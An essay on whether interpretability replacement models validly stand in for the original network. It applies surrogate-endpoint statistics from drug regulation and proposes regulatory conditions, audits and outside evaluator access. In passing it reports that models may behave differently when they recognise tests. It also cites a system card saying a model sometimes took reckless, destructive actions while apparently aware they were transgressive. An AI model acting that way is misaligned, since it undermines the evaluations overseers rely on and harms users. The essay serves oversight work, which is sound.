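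One objection is that editing the descriptions does change behavior. In a couplet where the description mentioned an intention to end on "rabbit", the developers changed the word to "mouse" and added the resulting difference in the reconstructed state to the model, which then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that the developers established this through an intervention, by steering the model and looking at its output, and not through the reconstruction score. The result is also relevant to the planning claim, because it comes from a Claude model and does not depend on a transcoder.

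The argument applies to replacement models. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the feature labelled "Texas" plays the role its label suggests. In the XOR network, only an intervention revealed the step that the CLT had skipped.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Even in the Dallas test, which Šekrst and Geld treat as the best available standard, the transcoder determined which directions counted as "Texas" and "California". The original network may divide the same information differently.

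The intervention can also fail to detect a wrong label. Šekrst and Geld describe a state that responds equally to Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It might stand for Texas, for those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. A useful test would produce different results depending on which interpretation is correct. For instance, a researcher could activate the state in a prompt that asks for a U.S. state's nickname. If it stands for Texas, the model should output "the Lone Star State". If it stands for large southern cities, there is no reason to expect that answer.

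The same problem is more serious for safety claims. In the work that introduced natural language autoencoders, making test prompts more realistic changed the measure of whether a model believed it was being tested, as the researchers had predicted. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would have changed in the same way. The manipulations show that some state distinguishes tests from real use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested.

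Activation patching does not depend on the transcoder, but its conclusion is less specific. A researcher could copy the original network's activations from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt and see whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". Patching from a prompt about Houston would be a good control, since the answer should stay "Austin". A successful patch from the Oakland prompt would show where the information that determines the answer is at that layer, but not whether it takes the form of a city, a state or an answer already chosen. The two methods work best together, with patching to confirm the location and features to test the more specific claim.

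Keeping the attention patterns fixed makes the intervention match the assumptions of the graph, so it is the right way to test the graph. When attention is not fixed, though, changing a feature may also change where the network attends. A researcher who wants to know what suppressing the Texas features does to the original network should therefore repeat the test with attention free to respond. If the results differ, the graph may be accurate about everything it includes but still predict the effect of the change poorly.

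## Estimating how often predictions carry over

When researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento", as predicted from the graph. This is good evidence about the Dallas prompt but weak evidence that predictions from other graphs will hold. One success in one attempt rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. Anyone who plans to rely on untested predictions needs to know how often such predictions hold. Measuring that rate requires running many interventions of the same kind and counting the failures.

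### Collecting pairs of effects

The researcher first defines a class of interventions, such as suppressing a state's features on prompts that ask for its capital, and samples from it at random. For each intervention, they record the change in output that the replacement model predicts, $\alpha$, and the change that occurs in the original network, $\beta$. They keep the sign of each change because errors in direction matter most, such as a predicted change of −3 when the actual change is +1.

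Plotting $\beta$ against $\alpha$ shows whether the predictions are on the right scale. If actual effects are consistently half the size of the predicted ones, a user can halve the predictions. Scatter around the fitted line, which the trial-level $R^2$ measures, is a bigger problem because rescaling can't remove it.

A large number of pairs can make an estimate look more precise than it is. A thousand pairs from ten prompts contain much less information about new prompts than a thousand pairs from a thousand prompts.

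### Why agreement on individual prompts is not enough

Schultzberg's proof, for AI products, that individual-level and trial-level validity are independent uses two small constructions.

In one hypothetical case, every product change raises the test score by 1 or 2 points. Within each change's experiment, the user outcome depends on the score and on nothing else about the change, so Prentice's fourth condition holds exactly. But the outcome rises with the score for a random half of the changes and falls for the other half, always by just enough to move the average outcome by 1 point. A change is therefore as likely to harm users as to benefit them, whether it raises the score by 1 point or 2.

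In the other construction, each change moves the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, so the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome exactly. Individual scores and outcomes also vary for unrelated reasons, which makes a single score only a rough sign of whether the change was in place. Knowing whether it was in place therefore still helps to predict the outcome, even given the score. So Prentice's condition fails in every experiment, although the surrogate is ideal for predicting a change's effect on users.

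### Removing the noise

Random error in measuring either effect makes the relation look weaker than it is. The reliability of each measurement is the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. The observed $R^2$ is the true $R^2$ multiplied by both reliabilities.

In Schultzberg's running example, an AI support agent, the true effects on the test score have a variance of 4 and the measurement error has a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. For the effects on users, both variances are 0.09 and the reliability is 0.5. A true $R^2$ of 0.6 then appears as

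$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24.$$

A team that saw 0.24 might abandon a useful test. It can correct the estimate by subtracting the average error variance from each observed variance before computing $R^2$. The covariance needs no correction if the two errors are unrelated. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, and the corrected one was too high by 0.03. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

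Measurements of networks are less noisy than measurements of users. If a conclusion covers a fixed list of prompts and the output is a logit, running both models again gives the same numbers, so there is no noise to correct for. The results are noisy when the prompts are a sample from a larger class, or when the researcher scores text sampled from the model.

A researcher will naturally measure both effects on the same prompts, so the errors in the two estimates are correlated, as in a clinical trial. Schultzberg found that an error correlation of 0.5 made a true $R^2$ of 0.60 look like 0.98. The researcher can avoid this by estimating the predicted effects on one half of the prompts and the actual effects on the other, or by estimating the covariance of the errors and subtracting that too.

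### Ship, test or kill

A team can't decide what to do with the next change from an $R^2$ alone. Schultzberg's rule bases that decision on the chance of being wrong about the direction of the effect. Given a change's test score, the team ships it without a live experiment if the chance that it fails to help users is at most some limit, and drops it if the chance that it helps is at most the same limit. The team runs a live experiment on every other change.

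With a limit of 10% and the support agent's $R^2$ of 0.6, the team ships changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points and rejects those that lower it by at least 3.02. It therefore ships 14% of changes and rejects 6% without testing them, which leaves 80% to test. Even with an $R^2$ of 0.9, the team would have to test more than half.

These figures assume that the team knows the true relation. When it has to estimate the relation from past changes, the rule can be too lax. In simulations, the actual error rate among shipped changes exceeded a 5% limit in 20% of histories of 100 changes and in 6% of histories of 400.

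The 183 Upworthy experiments mentioned earlier, in which no headline qualified to ship under Schultzberg's rule, tested alternative headlines on the website's readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline conveyed what the reader would get, and the analysis compared changes in this rating with changes in clicks. The relationship was weak, with a corrected $R^2$ of 0.023, and noise can't explain this because the reliabilities were 0.93 and 0.74. To ship, a headline would have needed to gain 134 points in its rating, but the largest possible gain was 100. Clarity was a poor surrogate for clicks to begin with, because a clear headline isn't necessarily tempting. The case is therefore a useful check that the rule doesn't lead to shipping changes based on a bad surrogate, but it isn't evidence about offline tests in general.

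### An illustrative example for a transcoder

The same calculation works for a replacement model. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that, across many interventions of one class, predicted and actual effects both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, that their covariance is 0.8, and that they follow a joint normal distribution. $R^2$ is then $0.8^2 = 0.64$. For a given prediction $\alpha$, the actual effect averages $0.8\alpha$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.64} = 0.6$. For a positive prediction, the chance of the wrong sign is

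$$P(\beta \le 0 \mid \alpha) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.8\,\alpha}{0.6}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Predicted effect | Average actual effect | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 25% |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 9% |
| 1.23 | 0.99 | 5% |
| 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.4% |

This replacement's surrogate threshold effect is 1.23, which is the smallest predicted effect that supports a confident claim about the original. This threshold allows a 5% chance of error in one direction. With the stricter two-sided 95% band from the earlier drug example, the threshold would be 1.47.

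The same threshold applies to negative predictions, so a researcher could accept the direction of any predicted effect above 1.23 or below −1.23 without running the original network. Only about 22% of interventions in this class would qualify. The prediction would have the wrong sign for about 2% of those, compared with 20% in the class as a whole. The size of an effect remains uncertain even when its direction is fairly certain. At a predicted effect of 1.23, the 95% range for the actual effect is about −0.2 to 2.2.

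The noise correction comes before this step. If the observed variances were 1.25 and 1.6, with the same covariance, the raw $R^2$ would be 0.32. Subtracting known error variances of 0.25 and 0.6 from the observed variances would bring $R^2$ back to 0.64.

### Why the published correlations cannot fill this role

Ameisen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and the effects of removing features. This correlation ignores the sign of each effect, so it doesn't measure how often the predicted direction is right. If every actual effect had exactly the predicted size but a random sign, the correlation would still be perfect, even though about half the predictions would have the wrong sign. Their separate check on the model's output has the same limitation because they measured the change as a KL divergence, which is never negative.

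The figure also pools every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, so it doesn't describe any particular class of intervention. It is based only on rankings, so nobody could derive a slope or a threshold from it either. Somebody with the original data could use the signed edges and signed changes to compute what is missing.

Der and colleagues tested whether graph edges predict the sign of an effect. They used three kinds of sparse autoencoder to build feature graphs for 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In each graph, they took the 40 strongest edges between layers, pushed the source feature slightly, and recorded how the input to the target feature changed. Across the resulting 36,000 pairs, the predicted and actual signs matched almost 100% of the time on average, and at least 95% in every graph.

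This is encouraging, but sign errors should be rarest on the strongest edges. In the invented example, a predicted effect of 2 has the wrong sign only 0.4% of the time, although $R^2$ is a moderate 0.64. The pushes were also small, which suits a graph built from linear approximations, and the targets were other features, not the model's answer. A high rate of matching signs here therefore doesn't establish a high rate for weaker edges, for removing a feature altogether, or for transcoders.

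### What counts as one class

Each rate is specific to a class of interventions, and pooling classes can produce a correlation that exists in none of them. In an example from Schultzberg, predicted and actual effects are uncorrelated within each of two classes. Both have a variance of 1 within each class, and both average −3 in one class and +3 in the other. The pooled $R^2$ is 0.81. A replacement model could get such a score by capturing only the obvious fact that suppressing "Austin" features makes "Austin" less likely relative to "Sacramento", while suppressing "Sacramento" features does the opposite. It might still be useless for predicting which of two "Austin" features matters more.

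Pooling classes also makes the decision rule less reliable. Schultzberg simulated two classes with $R^2$ values of 0.72 and 0.02, which pooled to 0.27. With an error limit of 5%, the pooled rule made errors on 10.6% of the changes it shipped from the weaker class. A rule fitted to that class alone would have sent every change to a test.

Real interventions on transcoder features vary just as widely. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) extends the Dallas swap to four kinds of two-step question. Using Gemma-2-2B and a public CLT, it suppresses the features for one item, activates those for another, and counts a success if the model then produces the second item's answer.

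| Question | Swaps | Successes | Successes with matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Overall, about 70% of the swaps succeeded, because nearly nine in ten of them concerned state capitals. That figure would be a badly wrong estimate for paintings. Even the capitals may not form a single class, since swaps hardly ever succeeded when the target was one of a few states, including Nevada and Vermont. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the model was unlikely to name those states' capitals in the first place.

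All four rates are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried seven combinations of features for each swap and kept the best. When the standard strength failed, they searched for one that worked. A similar search with random features rarely succeeded, so the effect is real, but a user who had to fix the combination and strength in advance should expect fewer successes.

The strength of an intervention also helps define its class. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of top-scoring features active at each token, usually 16. The usual attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active after an intervention. Removing one feature changed the active set in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases, but weakening it by a tenth did so in only 19 to 25%. A rate measured with weak interventions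 would therefore overstate how often predictions about removals carry over.

The choice of outcome also matters because a method's accuracy in predicting features can't be assumed to carry over to the model's answers. Li improved the graph by predicting which features would enter or leave the active set. On one pair of autoencoders, the median error in predicting the next layer's features fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is no better than predicting no change. But when Li used these more accurate features to predict how the model's preference for the correct verb form would change, the predictions got worse.

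Estimating the rate separately for different kinds of feature may also be worthwhile. Neuron-aligned features match the original MLP's slopes best, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that they make up at least 40% of an attribution graph's nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders tested, and at most a third in early layers. A rate estimated mostly from late features might therefore be too high for early ones, though nobody seems to have measured this.

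Researchers should fix the class before looking at the results, then split it by any factor they suspect changes the relation and compare the slopes. They can also fit the relation on some of the interventions and check whether it predicts the rest. Either check can miss a hidden subgroup. When Schultzberg drew one change in five from a second population with a weaker relation, the estimated $R^2$ was about right (0.34 against a true 0.33), but 26% of shipped changes were errors, well above the 10% limit.

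### Applying a rate to unusual prompts

The decision rule assumes that the next intervention comes from the same population as the earlier ones. Unusual prompts break that assumption, so a success rate from ordinary prompts is weak evidence about the disguised request for malware described earlier. Milder shifts can also make predictions less reliable. Der and colleagues found that the correlation between predicted and actual effects fell as conversations grew from two turns to six.

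Statisticians have two ways to apply evidence from one population to another. One, used by Liu and colleagues, is to adjust for differences in patients' measured characteristics. For a network, this would mean recording each prompt's length, language and reconstruction gap, then giving more weight to the tested prompts that resemble the new ones. This can work if the new prompts are a different mix of familiar kinds. It can't work for the disguised request if no tested prompt resembles it.

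Hsiao and Parast instead let the relation differ from study to study and estimate from past studies how much it varies. A researcher could treat each kind of prompt as a study, but this would take more data than the four success rates in the table. Those rates average 53%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, so the standard 95% prediction interval for a fifth kind of prompt runs from 0 to 100%. Knowing that predictions usually hold for capitals and books is therefore almost no help in judging a new kind of prompt without testing it.

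### Choosing the clear graphs

Researchers tend to test the graphs they understand, which for Lindsey and colleagues were about a quarter of the total. If predictions held 90% of the time for that quarter and 50% of the time for the rest, testing only the graphs they understood would give a rate of 90%, although the rate for all graphs would be 60%.

The 90% figure would be a good estimate for a user who also relied only on clear graphs, provided that "clear" was defined by a rule anyone could apply before intervening, such as a minimum replacement score. A researcher's impression that a graph made sense is not such a rule, especially if it formed after a successful intervention.

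If a laboratory tests only the largest predicted effects and then applies the standard correction for noise, a mediocre replacement can end up with an estimated $R^2$ of 1. Selecting on the predicted effect narrows the range of effects, which normally makes a relation look weaker, but the correction can reverse this. Schultzberg describes a log that contains only changes whose measured effect on the test score was above average. The true $R^2$ is 0.6, the true effects have a variance of 1, and the error variance is 0.5. After selection, the measured score effects have a variance of only about 0.55, so subtracting the error variance leaves about 0.05. Dividing by that remainder pushes the estimated $R^2$ to its maximum of 1. A laboratory that knows the exact cutoff can use a statistical model that allows for it, but testing some small predicted effects too is safer.

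### Why random audits must continue

Once people trust a replacement model enough to stop checking some of its predictions, they stop collecting the evidence that would show the trust was misplaced. In the invented example, they would keep testing predicted effects below 1.23 and accept larger ones untested. Tests on the small effects could keep giving normal results even after the large predictions became worthless. Schultzberg proves that data from the tested range alone are compatible with any error rate in the untested range.

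In a simulation of such a failure, product changes with large gains in test score begin to do less for users partway through. The error rate among shipped changes rises to 31%, against a promised limit of 10%. A monitor that watches only the changes still going to live experiments detects the problem in 1.7% of runs. When the team also runs live experiments on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped without one, it detects the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem begins.

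A similar break could occur for a replacement model if developers continue training the original network but keep the old transcoders, or if users start writing new kinds of prompts. It could also occur if developers begin choosing changes because the replacement predicts good results, since they would then tend to keep changes whose benefits exist only in the replacement.

The predictions to audit have to be chosen at random, because an auditor who picks doubtful cases will overestimate the error rate and one who picks convincing cases will underestimate it. Each audit takes far less work than in a product trial, since it only requires running the original network with and without the intervention. If 59 predictions chosen at random from a class all have the right sign, the error rate in that class is below 5% with 95% confidence. After the developers retrain the network, the count has to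 start again.

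## How far regulators should rely on a stand-in

Drug regulators often have to act on a surrogate before anyone has confirmed that it predicts what happens to patients. The FDA has had formal rules for this since 1992, and experience with them shows which safeguards worked. AI regulators have no comparable rules for evidence about a model's internals, although AI companies have begun to publish such evidence to support their safety claims.

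### Validated and "reasonably likely" surrogates

The FDA calls a surrogate validated when it accepts the measurement as a reliable guide to patients' health, as it accepts blood pressure as a guide to stroke risk. A drug that improves a validated surrogate can get ordinary approval. A weaker category covers surrogates that are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, which have good mechanistic or clinical support but less proof. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, traces the distinction to Robert Temple, who worked at the FDA in the 1980s.

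The weaker category became the basis of accelerated approval, which the FDA created at the height of the AIDS epidemic. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a reasonably likely surrogate, but the company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. If the company doesn't run the trial, or the trial finds no benefit, the FDA can withdraw approval for that use.

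For three decades, companies could start confirmatory trials late and contest a withdrawal of approval at length. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The act also requires companies to report progress about every six months and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

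The path from the weaker category of surrogate to the stronger one is less clear. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance*, which summarizes an October 2025 expert meeting, compares two cases. A treatment's effect on the rate of kidney function decline predicts its effect on kidney failure very well, yet the FDA has accepted this surrogate only in some studies and settings. Progression-free survival, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies, is widely used even though its link to overall survival is often weak.

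### How often the benefit was confirmed

Surrogates support a large share of drug approvals. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study that found the FDA relied on them for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumors. They are also common outside accelerated approval. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes an analysis of drugs that the FDA had designated as breakthrough therapies. Over half of those that received traditional approval had relied on trials that measured a surrogate.

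The best figures on confirmed benefit concern cancer drugs. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43%. Ten uses had lost their approval and seven were still unresolved. The FDA had converted the other 29 to regular approval, so it converted at least nine without a confirmatory trial showing either benefit.

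The other 26 treatments may still help patients. Some trials were unfinished, and a trial can miss a real benefit if patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug. But many of the conversions were based on trials that measured progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate.

### Bevacizumab and aducanumab

Bevacizumab (Avastin) slows the growth of the blood vessels that supply a tumor. The FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in February 2008. In the supporting trial, adding it to chemotherapy raised median progression-free survival from about 6 months to nearly 12, but did not significantly lengthen patients' lives. Two later trials found gains in progression-free survival of only about one to three months, and again no significant gain in overall survival. In December 2010, the FDA proposed withdrawing the approval. The manufacturer contested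 this, but the FDA revoked the approval in November 2011. Doctors could still prescribe the drug for other cancers.

Progression-free survival misled the FDA as a surrogate in two ways. The effect on it shrank when researchers repeated the experiment, and even a real effect on it was weak evidence of an effect on overall survival. The Institute for Progress reports that progression-free survival has little validity as a surrogate in breast cancer but is highly predictive in advanced colorectal cancer. "Highly predictive" overstates the colorectal result, since Molenberghs found a trial-level $R^2$ of only 0.57.

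The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 despite strong evidence against the surrogate. Aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, but several large trials of other drugs had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA's statisticians found no association between the change in amyloid and the clinical results in aducanumab's main trials, and the agency's advisory committee recommended against approval. The FDA gave the drug's maker, Biogen, until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial.

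Three members of the advisory committee resigned. Aducanumab cost $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the US health program for older people, decided to pay for it only within approved studies, in effect imposing a condition that the regulator had not. Biogen later abandoned the drug. Amyloid may still be somewhat useful as a surrogate, since the FDA gave full approval in 2023 to lecanemab, another drug that clears it, after a trial found modestly slower decline. But that trial tested lecanemab and could not have justified approving aducanumab two years earlier.

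### Old surrogates and new ones

Since 2018 the FDA has published a table of surrogates it has accepted or would accept. The table now has more than 200 entries, and the Federation of American Scientists complains that it gives no evidence for any of them. Drug developers nevertheless treat an entry as a sign that the FDA accepts the surrogate, and design their trials accordingly. There is often little evidence for a surrogate. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, it found no published meta-analysis comparing treatment effects on the surrogate with effects on patients. Of the other 15, only three showed consistently strong associations.

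A newer route is much stricter. Under a law passed in 2016, the FDA can qualify a biomarker for a stated context of use, and any company may then use it for that purpose. Bone mineral density, used in trials of osteoporosis drugs, is the only surrogate endpoint to have completed this process for pivotal trials. According to the Institute for Progress's follow-up essay on that case, a group of academics began the work in 2013, pooled data on more than 150,000 patients from 50 randomized trials, and applied to the FDA in 2018. The FDA qualified the surrogate in December 2025.

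The researchers needed no new trials because osteoporosis trials already measured bone density. Much of the delay came from finding the data, which were scattered among companies, and negotiating permission to use them. The researchers had about $2 million for the whole project, while a single large trial that counts fractures can cost more than $500 million. For both spinal and other fractures, at least one measure of bone density reached an $R^2$ above 0.65.

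Fluoride remains an exception because it raised bone density without preventing fractures. It changes the chemistry of the bone mineral and makes it brittle, whereas nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act through the cells that build and break down bone. Evidence from those drugs therefore doesn't cover a drug that works like fluoride.

The Institute for Progress argues that the two routes together misplace scrutiny, because old surrogates escape review while new ones face years of it. The bone density case also shows why regulators shouldn't respond to bad surrogates by abandoning surrogates altogether. A trial that counts fractures typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 patients and takes three to five years or more. A trial with bone density as the endpoint would need an estimated 500 to 1,000 patients, take less than 18 months, and cost under $100 million. Small companies could then afford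 trials that are now too expensive for them.

If regulators relied on surrogates, patients would get effective drugs sooner and companies would have more reason to develop them. The 2015 study estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23%. Some preventive treatments might never be tested without a surrogate, because a trial that waited for the disease itself would last decades.

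### Interpretability in companies' safety documents

The clearest examples of interpretability in a safety argument come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, was the first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. One concern was that the model might behave well in tests because it recognized them as tests. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations became more active over the later stages of training. Although these features came from an autoencoder, Anthropic's researchers then steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself along them to see how its behavior changed.

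The researchers took a similar approach with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, they looked for signs that the model had recognized a test without saying so, and studied whether suppressing the relevant internal representations changed its behavior. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, they trained their sparse autoencoder on one layer of a snapshot taken during post-training. If the released model differs from that snapshot, someone has to check that the features still work the same way.

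Interpretability can also support a warning. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. A feature active during such actions could represent wrongdoing or only the appearance of risky code, so its activity alone is not enough to show that the model was "aware". But a mistaken warning mainly causes unnecessary checking, while mistaken reassurance could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

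In Anthropic's next *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, interpretability serves mainly as a check on other evidence. The alignment findings in the executive summary come from behavioral tests and from monitoring the model in use. Analyses of model internals take up about four of the card's more than 200 pages, in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

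Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a broader safety argument, and one of its main claims is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Claims that something is absent are the hardest to support with a replacement model. The report supports this one with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adverse training, an examination of the actual training process, and the alignment assessment. The evidence about internals is part of the alignment assessment, so even a serious flaw in that evidence would not undermine the other three arguments.

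Public rules give regulators little guidance on judging evidence from a replacement model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it sets no standard for interpretability findings. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have appropriate access to models, but doesn't specify what this means in practice. Neither document establishes how much weight regulators should give a feature or an attribution graph, or requires companies to test it on the original network.

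### What outside evaluators can test

A regulator that wants an independent check needs someone who can intervene on the original network. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six evaluators have company laptops and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, including information about model architecture.

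Access on these terms would probably allow METR to repeat an intervention on a model's internals, though its published work so far addresses other subjects. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outside reviewers with enough information can evidently dispute a specific judgment while accepting a company's overall conclusion.

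OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. It had previously given some outside testers early versions of its models and versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI says it also gave them direct access to the models' written reasoning in several cases. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with four organizations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

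| Evaluator | Main task at OpenAI | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and monitoring |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, with their raw written reasoning |
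| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

Only Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a stated role in analyzing internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and comments that this resembles contract work. Goodfire will publish some of the findings, and they may well make the models safer. But a regulator needs an evaluator whose task is to test OpenAI's claims.

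The other terms of access matter too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says its access is not "employee-like". Transluce can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Reading a model's written reasoning is useful, but it doesn't let anyone suppress a feature and see whether the answer changes.

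### A proposal for conditional reliance

Regulators could rely on a conclusion from a replacement model only for a stated use and under certain conditions, somewhat as the FDA treats a "reasonably likely" surrogate endpoint. The scheme below is a proposal, and no regulator appears to have adopted it for interpretability evidence.

Suppose that a company's employees review its customer-service model's answers for leaked passwords. An attribution graph suggests that a group of "credentials" features drives the leaks. The company wants to suppress these features and stop the review. A regulator could agree on terms like these:

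- Stated use: the company may rely on suppressing the listed features to prevent password leaks in version 3 of the model, for customer-service requests in English.
- Confirmatory test: an outside evaluator draws 299 new requests at random and runs the original network on each, with and without the features. Suppression must cut the average leak rate by an agreed amount and must not make a leak more likely on any request.
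- Expiry: permission ends when the company retrains the model or begins using it for other kinds of request.
- Withdrawal: if this test or a later random audit fails, human review resumes within a day, and any appeal takes place afterwards.

The number 299 comes from the same calculation as the 59 predictions in the earlier discussion of audits. If suppression backfired on 1% of requests, the chance of seeing no case among 299 would be $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. Finding no cases therefore puts the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. That limit might still be far too high for a company that made ten million replies a month, so the regulator would have to consider the number of users when setting it.

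Unlike the confirmatory trial in accelerated approval, the test should normally come before anyone relies on the conclusion. The FDA lets patients have a drug before the trial ends because the trial may take years and some patients can't wait. Running a network on 299 requests may take minutes, so the company has no comparable reason to act before testing.

Provisional reliance makes more sense when the outcome is slow to appear. The test in the example shows that the model leaks fewer passwords on sampled requests. The company might need a year of records to find out whether criminals also break into fewer customer accounts, because that depends on other factors too, such as how attackers adapt. The replacement is a surrogate for the original network, and the original network's test results are a surrogate for harm in the world. The first link can be tested at once, and a regulator could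 set a deadline for evidence on the second.

The confirmatory test must use the original network. Finding the same features in a second transcoder would be useful evidence, but it would only check one stand-in against another, much as some cancer drugs that improved one surrogate measure were confirmed by improvement in another. The evaluator should also choose the requests and run the test. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a company whose drug is already on sale has little incentive to run a study that might undermine its surrogate, and an AI company would be in the same position.

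Expiry matters more for AI than for medicine because an approved drug remains the same molecule, while developers keep training their models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version before release misses risks that arise earlier, when a company is already using the model internally. A permission for the released version would therefore not cover the versions the company had used during development. To renew a permission after retraining, the evaluator can rerun the test on new requests if the features still exist, which is much less work than finding the mechanism in the first place.

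The company has to keep the alternative available so that withdrawal can be quick. If it has dismissed its reviewers, the regulator must respond to a failed test by either tolerating the leaks or shutting down the service. The regulator should also decide in advance what counts as failure. The FDA took almost a year to revoke bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer after proposing to do so, partly because the agency and the manufacturer disagreed about what the new trials showed.

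The stated use also determines whether a test is necessary. Šekrst and Geld describe how descriptions from a natural language autoencoder led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples. The researchers did not need a confirmatory test because they could then read the examples themselves. A company that wants to remove a safeguard on the basis of a feature needs such a test.

### Cost, secrecy and false precision

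The most practical objection is the expense. Training transcoders for a large model takes a lot of computing power, and Šekrst and Geld add that tracing and interpreting the graph for each prompt takes a lot of human effort. Every company can use an osteoporosis surrogate once it has qualified, but features found in one company's model are of little direct use for another's. Each company would have to pay for its own validation and repeat some of it after retraining.

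Strict rules might also discourage companies from looking inside their models. Behavioral tests are surrogates too, since a model's answers before release stand in for what it will do afterwards. If regulators demanded confirmation for interpretability but not for behavioral tests, they would repeat the FDA's mistake of scrutinizing new surrogates and neglecting old ones. The conditions should therefore apply to any evidence a company uses to justify removing a safeguard, but they need not apply to exploratory work.

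Secrecy is harder to overcome. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers who saw only the conclusions could not judge whether they would have reached the same ones. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

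Secrecy doesn't have to prevent a confirmatory test, because the public can learn much from the result without knowing which features the company changed. A report could state the claim in plain language, the kinds of prompt used, the number of tests and the number of failures. The regulator would need to see the rest. Transluce's agreement is a partial example, since the complete version of its findings goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of OpenAI's management but isn't a public authority.

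The objection about false precision is the most serious, because better testing could make the problem worse. A report of 299 successes in 299 tests is weak evidence about requests unlike those in the sample, such as an attacker's. But it looks conclusive, and officials may remember the number and forget this limit. Drug developers have made a similar mistake with the FDA's table, taking a surrogate's presence in it as a sign of quality although the table gives no evidence.

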